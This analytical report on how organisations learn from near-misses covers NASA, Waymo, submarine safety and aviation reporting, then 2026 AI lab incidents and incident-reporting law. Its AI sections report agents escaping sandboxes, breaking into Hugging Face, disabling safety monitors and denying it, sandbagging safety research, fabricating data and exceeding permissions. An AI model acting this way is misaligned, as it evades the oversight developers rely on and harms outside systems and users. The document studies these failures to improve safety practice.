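The contrast supports the view that a leader has less to lose by being open than a company struggling to catch up. Cruise needed permits and investment to close the gap, and the truth about the crash threatened both. But Waymo had also watched Cruise lose its permits and then its business for withholding the facts, which would have taught any company to report promptly. We can't tell from these two crashes which explanation is right. If the second is right, Waymo was honest partly because it could learn from a close rival's mistakes, and it no longer has Cruise to learn from.

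### Hindsight and missing cases

Investigators usually study organisations because something has gone badly wrong. Suppose 300 organisations notice a warning sign and carry on, and six of them have an accident. Another 100 stop to investigate, and two of those have an accident. The accident rate is 2% in both groups, so stopping made no difference. But someone who read only the eight accident reports would find that six organisations had ignored a warning, and might well blame the accidents on that. NASA and Thiokol made the same kind of error when they left the undamaged flights out of their comparison.

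Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge the warnings that came before it. In a 1975 study, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them that a particular side had won, and they rated that result as more likely than did people who were not told the outcome. They also thought the facts pointing towards it were more relevant.

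An investigator who knows that foam destroyed Columbia will notice every memo about foam. NASA's managers had to pick those memos out from many others. The Columbia board counted more than 4,000 parts whose failure could destroy a shuttle, and NASA had waived its own requirements for over 3,000 of them. Vaughan made a similar point about the O-rings, where a flight with damage was often followed by several without any. The managers were therefore less likely to see the foam problem as clearly as the board did, though this does not excuse them, since waiving the rules for so many critical parts is itself a reason for alarm.

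The Cyber Safety Review Board accepted that any one of Microsoft's failings might have been understandable and based its criticism on all of them together. A long list of failings is limited evidence, because a thorough search of any large company after a disaster would probably produce one. The board's comparison with Amazon and Google is better evidence, since those companies faced the same hackers and made different choices, but it would be stronger if the board had searched their records as closely as Microsoft's.

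The Waymo case is less affected by hindsight. The school district and Waymo put their positions in writing before anyone knew how the case would end, and no car has hit a child because of the original fault, as far as Waymo's recall filing shows. If one had, readers could easily take the same letters as proof of recklessness.

### A leader that kept learning

Investigators rarely examine successful organisations that kept looking for faults, but the US Navy's submarine service is unusually well documented. In April 1963 the submarine Thresher sank with 129 people on board. The Navy responded with the SUBSAFE programme, which covers every part that keeps water out of a submarine or helps it return to the surface. Staff must have written evidence that each part meets its specification, and the people who approve the evidence are not responsible for the schedule.

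Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat. Since then it has lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, which had not been through the full submarine safety programme. Staff still study the loss of the Thresher every year. The Columbia board found that the Navy's nuclear reactor programme had trained more than 5,000 people in the lessons of Challenger since 1996, while NASA had no comparable training about its own accident.

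The Navy had no commercial competitor and was the only buyer of American submarines, so an organisation can keep learning without the risk of losing customers. But the Navy did have a military rival, the Soviet fleet, for the first 28 years of the programme. The programme also began after a disaster, the loss of the Thresher, which its staff have remembered ever since. An AI lab that gained a decisive lead without a serious accident would have to maintain the same discipline without such a memory, or draw on another organisation's accident, as the Navy did with Challenger.

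Even this record needs some caution, because six decades with one loss is also a success streak. From 1985 to 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Washington State falsified strength tests on at least 240 batches of steel castings for the Navy's submarines. The programme required written evidence, but this did not expose the fraud because the evidence was false. No submarine sank because of the castings, and the fraud came to light only when a colleague at the foundry noticed suspicious test results.

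## How frontier AI labs handled warning signs in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were close rivals in 2026, and all three published accounts of things their models had done wrong. Their conduct is evidence of how well AI labs learn from near-misses under strong competition, and a baseline for judging what a decisive lead might change.

OpenAI's handling of warning signs is the most fully documented. In July 2026, some of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. By then, people at OpenAI had been seeing signs of trouble for six weeks.

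### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI described warning signs in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August 2026. The company trains and tests agents in sandboxes, isolated computers that are supposed to have little or no contact with the outside world. Agents sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal package server called Artifactory. In May, agents that could not finish their tasks began leaving notes for one another on this server. Some also reached the internet during tasks where OpenAI had forbidden it.

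| Date (2026) | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | Nothing that OpenAI has described |
| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the internal network | Traced the activity to a hacking test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken control of the package server, found after it crashed | Took the server offline, rebuilt it and restarted the tests on 7 July |
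| 17 July | Hugging Face's announcement, a day earlier, of a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of internal credentials | Began stopping the test and investigating |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Contacted Hugging Face, and told the public a day later |

The events of late May were already a safety failure, because the agents had escaped the limits OpenAI set for them. They were also a near-miss, because the agents could have done serious harm outside the company but apparently had not. OpenAI later found that agents had also used some Hugging Face users' exposed credentials that day, but it does not say whether the team knew this at the time.

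The June alert came during ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. Responders found that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the test did not need to stop, and two weeks later the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI took the server offline only after agent activity had overloaded and crashed it. Similarly, Microsoft staff changed what they did in response to an outage, but not in response to the silent risk from an old security key. But OpenAI's July responders might have acted just as firmly without the crash, because they had better evidence than their colleagues in June, including an unauthorised user and other signs that agents had administrator control.

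To fix the weakness they had found, they removed the password that agents had been sharing, blocked the route to administrator control and told the server's maker about the flaw. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed, but on 8 July the agents found another way out. The three failures were weak evidence that the repairs had worked, because even if each attempt had a 63% chance of success, three in a row would still fail 5% of the time.

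Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of source code while looking for answers to the test.

Missing the May warning may also have made the July breach more likely. Unlike a space shuttle that flew with damaged O-rings, an AI model in training learns from what it does, because training strengthens whatever earns a reward. OpenAI found that the agents that rebuilt the message board in July came from a model it had trained while the first board existed. During one of that model's training runs, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks, and training had rewarded some of this probing. Stopping the training in May might therefore have prevented this habit as well as the first escape.

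### Why nobody stopped the test

The on-call staff's reasoning on 27 June is unclear. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report did not include employees' reasoning. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups that studied the agents' behaviour, to examine only 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the decisions in May and June.

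The agents' behaviour may have looked normal to staff. ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so staff could have seen hacking in the logs as a sign that the test was working. If so, they made much the same mistake as the participants who judged the lucky manager in Dillon and Tinsley's experiment.

OpenAI's own account points more towards poor communication. A team had seen the message board in May and the on-call responders had identified it in June, but the leaders responsible for the July response did not know that it existed or why it mattered. This can happen without anyone misjudging a near-miss. The May team could have been alarmed and still had no effect on July's decisions if its concerns never reached the people making them.

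Staff may also have been unsure who could stop a test. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can halt a run or approve its restart. The promise suggests that these points were not clear to everyone before.

OpenAI already used other AI models to monitor its agents' chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces as it works. These monitors covered many training runs and most of the coding agents that staff used, but not the tests in which the breach began. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitors it had in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with knowledge of the incident.

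Another warning sign was in ExploitGym itself, where OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. The test's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198. If each task counts once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Removing the impossible tasks, or giving agents a safe way to give up, might have prevented much of the trouble even if no one had noticed the message board.

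Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of the breach. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, wrote that OpenAI did not know until Hugging Face told it several weeks later. In OpenAI's timeline, its own alert on 19 July started the investigation, but OpenAI confirmed the link by comparing records with Hugging Face, which had already announced the break-in. Hugging Face's records mattered in both accounts, and a victim can complain whether or not the lab has rivals.

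### Pausing training and changing the alarm rules

OpenAI's response to the breach slowed its model development. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible. It later paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the end of August. The company also moved staff to security and safety. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that it had delayed the release of its Astra model as well.

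OpenAI accepted long delays while it had close rivals, which a simple reading of the racing model would not predict. But the pause came after a public breach, when another breach could have harmed the company more than the delay. The breach also brought legal scrutiny, though Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI only in late August, after the pause had begun. Other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. OpenAI had not paused for the warnings in May and June, when only its own staff knew of them. The sequence fits Cyert and March's theory that firms start searching for solutions when results fall short of a target.

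OpenAI also now requires responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas at NASA it fell on the engineers who wanted to stop. Under this rule, staff on 27 June would have had to stop the test if they could not show that the scanning was harmless.

The rule will be harder to keep if most alarms are false. Suppose the monitors raise 20 severe alerts a week, and one in 1,000 is about a real escape. Staff would correctly dismiss about a thousand alerts for each one that mattered, and could easily start dismissing them out of habit. The State Department's staff avoided that habit when their "Big Yellow Taxi" alert went off.

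Much of the new protection also depends on monitors that read models' reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that, in OpenAI's tests, Astra's chain of thought revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour than older models' did. The monitors may therefore work best on the older models whose failures OpenAI used to improve its monitoring.

Whether these changes are enough depends partly on what went wrong. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company at first saw the breach mainly as a security problem, and only later as a case of models using misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers did not want, to solve hard tasks. A security fix closes the hole, but addressing the models' behaviour also requires asking why the agents were looking for holes and whether they will look for more. The repairs in early July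 closed holes, but the agents found others within days.

Many security experts thought basic controls could have prevented a lot of the incidents. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that they resulted from weak controls combined with models that had improved faster than expected. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI still mistakenly regarded the problem as "mostly prosaic." A lab could learn most of what it needs from a competent audit if the security experts are right, but if Mowshowitz is right, each repair could add to a false impression that the problem is under control.

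OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in a blog post published the same day it wrote that they "should have". Only "should have" admits a mistake, since "could have" might describe bad luck.

### The September disclosure procedure

OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach one day after linking it to its own agents. It was slower to disclose another incident. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published evidence of roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not made the episode public, then promised rules for disclosing such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

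OpenAI's rules for disclosing safety incidents appeared on 16 September. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) explains that any employee may flag a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams then review. OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, usually those involving other companies, take longer. Staff who want to publish a case but are overruled can appeal to senior leaders.

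If these rules had existed in May, someone on the team that saw the message board could have flagged it on the 26th. For a minor investigation, OpenAI would have aimed to publish by 11 June, a month before its agents entered Hugging Face. The people who handled the July crash might also have learned of the case from the write-up.

However, the targets are loosest when an outside company is involved, as Hugging Face was. OpenAI can publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but legal and security obligations may delay the details. The procedure also starts only when somebody recognises a problem. An on-call engineer who thought the scanning on 27 June was a normal part of the test would have had no reason to report it.

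OpenAI published six cases with the new rules. In one, a model in the Astra family wrote summaries of its work that included instructions to ignore its developers' messages. In another, a model made up earnings data it could not find. The earliest case dated from October 2025, when a model uploaded a user's material to a public website without asking. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes all six as behaviour the company had observed in the previous six months. If both dates are right, the company took more than four months to notice the October case, and a 12-day deadline would have made no difference before then.

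Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) counted 19 published cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June. OpenAI probably found some of these because it had started searching its old records, so the cluster does not show that its models behaved worse in those months.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune that voluntary disclosure has limits and that existing US transparency laws would not have covered these events. A company that discloses voluntarily can stop, and it is most likely to be tempted to when a case is embarrassing. OpenAI's silence about the wiki is a reason to take that concern seriously.

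### The view that the breach was a one-off

In the technical report, OpenAI called the breach "an outlier scenario" that required several unlikely conditions at once. The test contained impossible tasks, the models kept working on them for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their goals. An employee who accepts this explanation could reasonably expect the danger to pass once OpenAI removes those conditions.

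But similar conditions had come together in May, when agents working on different tasks from those in July could not get the files they needed. They kept trying, left one another messages and reached the internet. Agents set up a message board again within days of the July repairs. These events are not independent, because the July agents came from a model that had trained during the earlier episode. They could all reflect bad behavior that one model had learned.

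That explanation does not cover the October and January cases, in which models uploaded files to public websites months before the first message. It also does not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, a different model, which tried to hide mistakes during its training. Fried and Sabin concluded that it was increasingly clear the breach was not an isolated incident.

The disagreement is partly about what people are counting. OpenAI describes the break-in at Hugging Face as the most severe activity of its kind by its models, so that incident may have been exceptionally severe, but agents ignored limits to finish a task much more often. A lab that counts only its agents' break-ins at other companies will find one or two and may reasonably call them rare, but it will miss the many smaller cases in which agents exceeded their permissions and it could have caught the problem early.

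In October, OpenAI described another kind of failure, in which agents carrying out tasks had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring and one then denied having done so (ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026)). A monitor that an agent has switched off produces no alerts, so even attentive staff can mistake the silence for good behavior. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without saying so.

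The argument about dominance is mostly about people becoming complacent after success. These cases involve another danger, which has little to do with attitude and which a dominant lab would also face. Such a lab might have more money for independent checks on its monitors, but fewer outsiders with comparable models would be able to tell it what to check for.

### Learning from rivals' disclosures

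OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach on 21 July. Nine days later, Anthropic announced that its own models had broken into real systems during security tests. Meta followed in August and Google in September. The Indian Express reported Google's case under the headline *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four of its incidents. It had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the models reckless for giving too little weight to evidence that the systems around them were real, but found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. OpenAI's models had escaped from a sandbox, which Anthropic's did not have to do, but both companies had trusted a barrier between a test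 and the outside world without checking it well enough.

The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the other labs to search their records. An engineer who read that a rival's agents had broken into another company during a hacking test would have an obvious reason to check the logs of similar tests. Learning this way would have been far less damaging for the other labs than waiting for a victim to contact them.

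There are other explanations. Some labs may already have known about their incidents and found it easier to admit them after OpenAI had received most of the bad publicity. Their models may also have become capable of such break-ins at about the same time, so that several labs would have found cases that summer anyway. Records of when each lab began its search would help settle this. A lab that started looking on 22 July was probably responding to OpenAI, while one that had started in June was not.

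OpenAI's disclosure may have helped the public learn about a problem the labs shared, even if the other labs already knew about it. Hugging Face and other potential victims had good reason to want that information, whichever lab's agents were responsible.

In the earlier example of five labs with independent designs, competition helped because one lab's model might have a fault that the others lacked. Here, four labs all had models that went beyond the limits of a test. A rival whose models share the other labs' faults reveals fewer new ones, but its accidents are better evidence of what is happening at those labs.

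Suppose four labs have the same fault and each has an independent 10% chance of discovering it in any month. A lab on its own would take ten months on average to find it. With four labs, the chance that at least one finds it in a given month is 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%, so the first discovery takes about three months on average. The other three labs benefit only if the discoverer publishes what it found, rather than leaving them to learn of the fault through their own accidents.

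OpenAI presented its early findings at the Black Hat security conference in August, and later that month released 37 pages on what had happened and what it planned to change. Other labs could use this information to check how their tests connect to the internet and whether their agents can leave messages for one another. They could learn less about how to judge a warning, because OpenAI gave few details of its staff's decisions.

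The leading labs agreed that they needed more time, even though they were competing. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a temporary pause on developing new frontier models. Wheatley reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk supported him, and that Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis echoed the call. If every lab observed a pause, each would gain some of the extra time that a leader has in the racing model, without any of them needing to be far ahead.

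Other AI executives warned that a slowdown could help the leading labs entrench their position. That could happen if the rules stopped newcomers from catching up, although several close rivals at the top could still learn from one another's failures. A pause that only some labs observed would be a larger risk to learning, because a company that kept training while the others stopped could gain the decisive lead that the rest had hoped nobody would have.

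### Close rivals and missed warnings

OpenAI missed its warnings even though it had close competitors, so competition does not ensure that a lab acts on near-misses. Its rivals also did not catch their own models' intrusions in time to prevent them. A lab under strong pressure to build a better product can still fail to pass a message from one team to another.

OpenAI has not said why the on-call staff let ExploitGym continue, but poor communication between teams is enough to explain it. Competition might even have contributed, because staff racing competitors could be reluctant to interrupt a test whose results they need for a release. However, stopping one test for a day would have done the company little harm.

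The case also does not fit the pessimistic argument about dominance very well, because that argument starts with a lab that has had a long run of success. In May, OpenAI had tested its sandbox and had not yet had a breach of this kind, so some staff may have trusted the sandbox too much. By October, it had published 19 cases of misbehaviour and no longer had a clean record for staff to misread. If nobody acted on the warnings because nobody knew whose job it was, a less successful lab with the same procedures could have missed them just as easily.

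No dominant lab went through the same events, so we can't directly compare OpenAI with one. But OpenAI would still have received some of the same feedback if it had been two years ahead of its competitors. Its monitoring would have raised the same alerts, Hugging Face would have noticed intruders and announced the break-in, and the attorneys general would have had questions. The Nightingale Collective could also still have found the posts on the wiki.

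If OpenAI had been two years ahead of its rivals, there would probably have been no reports from Anthropic, Meta and Google, since their models might not have been capable of such intrusions. OpenAI would then have had less reason to doubt that its breach was an outlier. It could still have searched its own records and found the smaller cases, as it did in September, but without a similar accident elsewhere to suggest that they were there. A lab with that lead could also have paused its training for much longer without fear of losing its place.

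About eight weeks passed between the first sighting of the message board at OpenAI and the decision to stop the hacking test. If Anthropic, Meta and Google published the equivalent figures for their own incidents, researchers would know roughly how long labs with close rivals take to act on a warning, and could see whether that time grew or shrank if one lab pulled ahead.

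## Incident reporting to outside bodies

The basic case for incident reporting is that it can replace feedback a lab has lost or ignored. OpenAI kept the warnings of May and June 2026 to itself. An outside body that knew about the agents' message board would have had no release date to protect, and might have asked what the agents were doing there.

A report has to lead to several other things before it makes anyone safer. In the case of the agent whose command to delete a live database failed because a password had expired, five steps would be necessary:

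1. **Detect.** Someone at the lab notices the command in the log.
2. **Report.** The lab sends an account of it to the outside body.
3. **Investigate.** People who did not build the agent work out why it confused the two databases.
4. **Share.** The outside body warns other labs and customers that run similar agents.
5. **Check the fix.** Someone tests later whether the agent still tries to delete live data.

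If each of the five steps works 80% of the time, independently of the others, about 33% of near-misses (0.8^5) end in a confirmed fix. If the lab detects only 30% of its near-misses, the figure falls to 12%. A law that made the lab report every near-miss it detected would then raise the figure only to 15%.

### Why NASA collects pilots' mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same high ground. United had warned its own pilots, but it had no regular way to warn TWA's.

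The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were wary of it because the agency that would read their reports could also suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had expertise in aviation but no power to punish pilots, took over collecting and analysing the reports. The FAA still pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which has received well over a million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

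NASA removes the names of people who report and returns the part of the form that identifies them. FAA rules forbid the agency to use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports a violation within ten days can also escape a fine or suspension, provided the violation was inadvertent and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years. A pilot who has strayed from the assigned altitude therefore has a selfish reason to report it.

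NASA's analysts read the reports and, when they find a hazard, alert whoever can remove it. If several crews have misread a runway's markings, for example, the analysts can alert the airport but cannot order it to repaint them.

Nobody has measured how many accidents the system has prevented. Fatal airline accidents became much rarer after 1976, but airlines also gained better simulators and equipment that warns crews of high ground and other aircraft. Every American airline could use the system from the start, so there is no comparison group. The number of reports doesn't measure prevented accidents either, because it depends on how willing people are to write them. The better evidence comes from individual hazards that the system identified and someone then removed, though this shows that the system finds problems and doesn't show that it saves lives. Knowing about a near-miss also doesn't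 ensure that an airline learns from it. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, found that airlines learned little from near-misses that did not look dangerous.

Wei and Heim, who studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, say one of the design questions for AI is whether reports should go to a regulator or another agency. NASA's example supports using another agency, but AI engineers would need a different incentive to report. They have no licence to lose, so immunity from the regulator would matter little to them, and they are more likely to fear their employer. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that outside firms that evaluate models are not protected from retaliation.

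### Crash reports for driverless cars

The longest-running national requirement for AI developers to report incidents in the United States applies to cars. In June 2021 NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, ordered companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system, or a driver-assistance system that both steers and controls speed, was in use within 30 seconds before the crash. Companies had to report a serious crash within one day of learning of it. For driverless cars, they also had to file monthly reports of minor crashes.

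NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. It gave companies five days to report a serious crash and let them leave out minor ones that caused no more than $1,000 of damage. Companies also no longer had to report a crash involving a driver-assistance system just because a vehicle was towed.

The crash data are hard to compare across companies. In the first ten months or so of NHTSA's reporting order, companies reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance, and Tesla reported 273 of them. Tesla had far more of these cars on the road than most carmakers, and its cars sent crash data to the company automatically. Other carmakers often learned of a crash only if a customer complained. A company that installed better monitoring would therefore have looked more dangerous. NHTSA also did not collect miles driven under the order, and two companies could report the same crash. For years, Tesla asked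 NHTSA to withhold its descriptions of the crashes.

The reports have still been useful. In May 2024 NHTSA began investigating Waymo after 22 reports of crashes and odd driving, several of them about cars that had hit gates or chains. A single collision with a car-park gate would attract little attention, but a series of them suggests that the software has trouble detecting gates. A year later Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars over the fault, which it had already corrected. Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty for omitting from its reports that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

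But the order covers only crashes. When Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses in Austin, they hit nobody, so the order did not require Waymo to report these cases. California tried to collect something closer to near-misses. From the mid-2010s, it made companies report each year how often a test driver had taken over from the software. But companies decided which takeovers counted, and they could improve their figures by driving on easier roads.

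### The rules for frontier AI in late 2026

California's SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, lists four kinds:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this leads to death or injury.
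- A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm. The law reserves that term for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in one incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

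Under California law, a lab must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law covers models that a lab uses only internally, and the largest developers must also send Cal OES regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from that use. Members of the public can also report incidents through a confidential portal run by Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center.

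New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. Both use essentially California's definition but shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, object that New York's law selects models by the resources used to train them. They would consider a system's autonomy, where people use it and which tools it can operate. A small model with access to a hospital's prescriptions could do more harm than a large one that only answers trivia questions.

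The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice, which labs can sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines that depend on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. Signatories must then send updates until they have resolved the incident, and a final report afterwards.

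In October 2026, soon after Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. It then put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process for doing so (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." But Fischer and Presta note that no federal law clearly requires labs to report incidents like Anthropic's, so it is unclear what the government could do to a lab that refused.

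A day after the task force's first formal meeting, three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The document defines a "control incident" as a case in which an agent, without being told to, does something significant that breaches its operator's limits, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. A control near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. The case of the agent with the expired password would be an incident if its failed command had already breached a limit, and a near-miss if it had not.

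| Rule | Who reports | What counts | How fast | Near-misses | Internal testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Death, injury, catastrophic harm or dangerous deception | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Only some deception | Yes, if the event meets the definition |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large frontier developers | Essentially the same | 72 hours | Only some deception | Essentially as in California |
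| EU AI Act and Code | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | 2 to 15 days under the Code | No | Disputed before release |
| Federal demand | AI developers | Incidents involving their models | Immediately | Not clear | Yes, in the case that prompted it |
| Federal practices | Labs that choose to follow them | Agents overstepping their limits | No legal deadline | Yes | Yes |

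No lab therefore has to follow the broadest definition. SB 53 offers one way to change that, by letting California recognise a federal guidance document as an alternative to its own reporting rules if the document is at least as strict and aims to reduce catastrophic risk. A lab that chose to follow the document would then break state law if it failed to meet the document's standards. But labs could stay with California's narrower definition, and most would have little reason to switch.

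### The Hugging Face incident as a test

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they downloaded source code but injured nobody. California officials said the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the research organisation GovAI. Only the clause on deception came close to applying, and it would have required the state to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially raised the risk of a disaster with dozens of victims or a billion dollars in damage.

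California's governor vetoed a broader bill before signing SB 53, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both, called the veto a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had also opposed SB 53, but after the breach it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A stricter law would also make OpenAI's rivals disclose the same kind of event.

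OpenAI notified the EU. It is unclear whether it had to, because stolen source code is not obviously serious harm to property. Fischer and Presta note that the European Commission has said serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. The AI Act also exempts research and testing on models before their release, and the model mainly responsible was a research model. They write that the EU's AI Office found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, but Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic were still only planned.

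Europe's scrutiny may have been justified, but it could discourage other labs from reporting voluntarily. If OpenAI was investigated because it reported something the law did not require it to report, a cautious lawyer at another lab would advise against doing the same. Aviation avoids this problem because pilots can report to NASA, which does not decide their punishment.

Faster deadlines would have made no difference once OpenAI understood what had happened, because it told the public within a day, and New York's future limit is 72 hours. The weeks before the breach mattered more. The agents' scanning of the internal network, which staff traced on 27 June, would probably count as a control incident under the October practices. If a law had used that definition with a 72-hour deadline, the government would have had a report by 30 June, 11 days before the agents started running code on Hugging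 Face's servers. The report would have helped only if someone had read it in that time and asked OpenAI to stop the test.

### GovAI's proposals

Kara's brief for GovAI makes seven recommendations:

1. Require reports of near-misses as well as incidents.
2. Include what models do in training, in evaluation and in internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses.
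4. Make it easier to tell whose agent did something.
5. Specify which data developers must keep.
6. Try out safe harbours, which give a company some legal protection if it reports early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan their fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

The first two would have brought the May and June events within the rules. The fourth addresses a problem Hugging Face had in July, when it knew somebody had broken in but needed OpenAI's records to confirm whose agents had done it. The third and seventh cover steps that existing laws mostly leave out. An independent investigator with access to staff could have asked why the on-call team let the hacking test continue, which OpenAI's report left unclear.

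CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends a similar mixture: mandatory reports for defined incidents, voluntary reports for everything else, a channel for reports from the public, and an independent agency to investigate serious cases.

#### Too many trivial reports

A duty to report near-misses could produce so many reports that the few important ones are overlooked. Suppose a lab's agents do ten million jobs a day. If one job in a million led to a near-miss, the lab would file about 3,650 reports a year, which is easily manageable, since the Aviation Safety Reporting System has handled around 100,000 a year. But if one job in 10,000 did, the lab would file 365,000.

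An AI regulator could follow the approach of NHTSA's order, which requires quick reports on serious cases and a monthly return for the rest. It could ask for full accounts of near-misses that came close to affecting outsiders' systems, and only a count of other near-misses, along with the total number of jobs the AI ran. The crash data lacked an equivalent of that total. According to Sidhu and colleagues, mature high-risk industries monitor near-misses systematically, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. A regulator would therefore have to start with a rough threshold for full accounts and adjust it as reports came in.

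#### Legal exposure

The more candid an incident report is, the more useful it is to someone suing the company. Hoefer notes that a report may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. If a report can cost a lab $50 million in court, the lab's lawyers will want to remove the details that other labs need.

IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests safe harbours for companies that take part, penalties for misreporting, and independent auditors to detect it. The federal government may be moving towards safe harbours. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the news page of the software company Emergent, reports that the task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents.

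A safe harbour for companies would go further than NASA's ASRS, which protects an individual who made an honest mistake but not an airline that skipped maintenance. If prompt reporting excused a lab from all penalties, the lab could take a reckless risk and avoid punishment by reporting any resulting failure. A narrower rule could keep the report out of court while letting victims sue on other evidence, and could exclude deliberate violations, as the FAA does.

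#### Dependence on what the lab detects

Reporting deadlines usually start when a lab discovers an incident, which may be long after it happened. Another of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. A three-day deadline could have shortened the delay of more than two months by only a few days.

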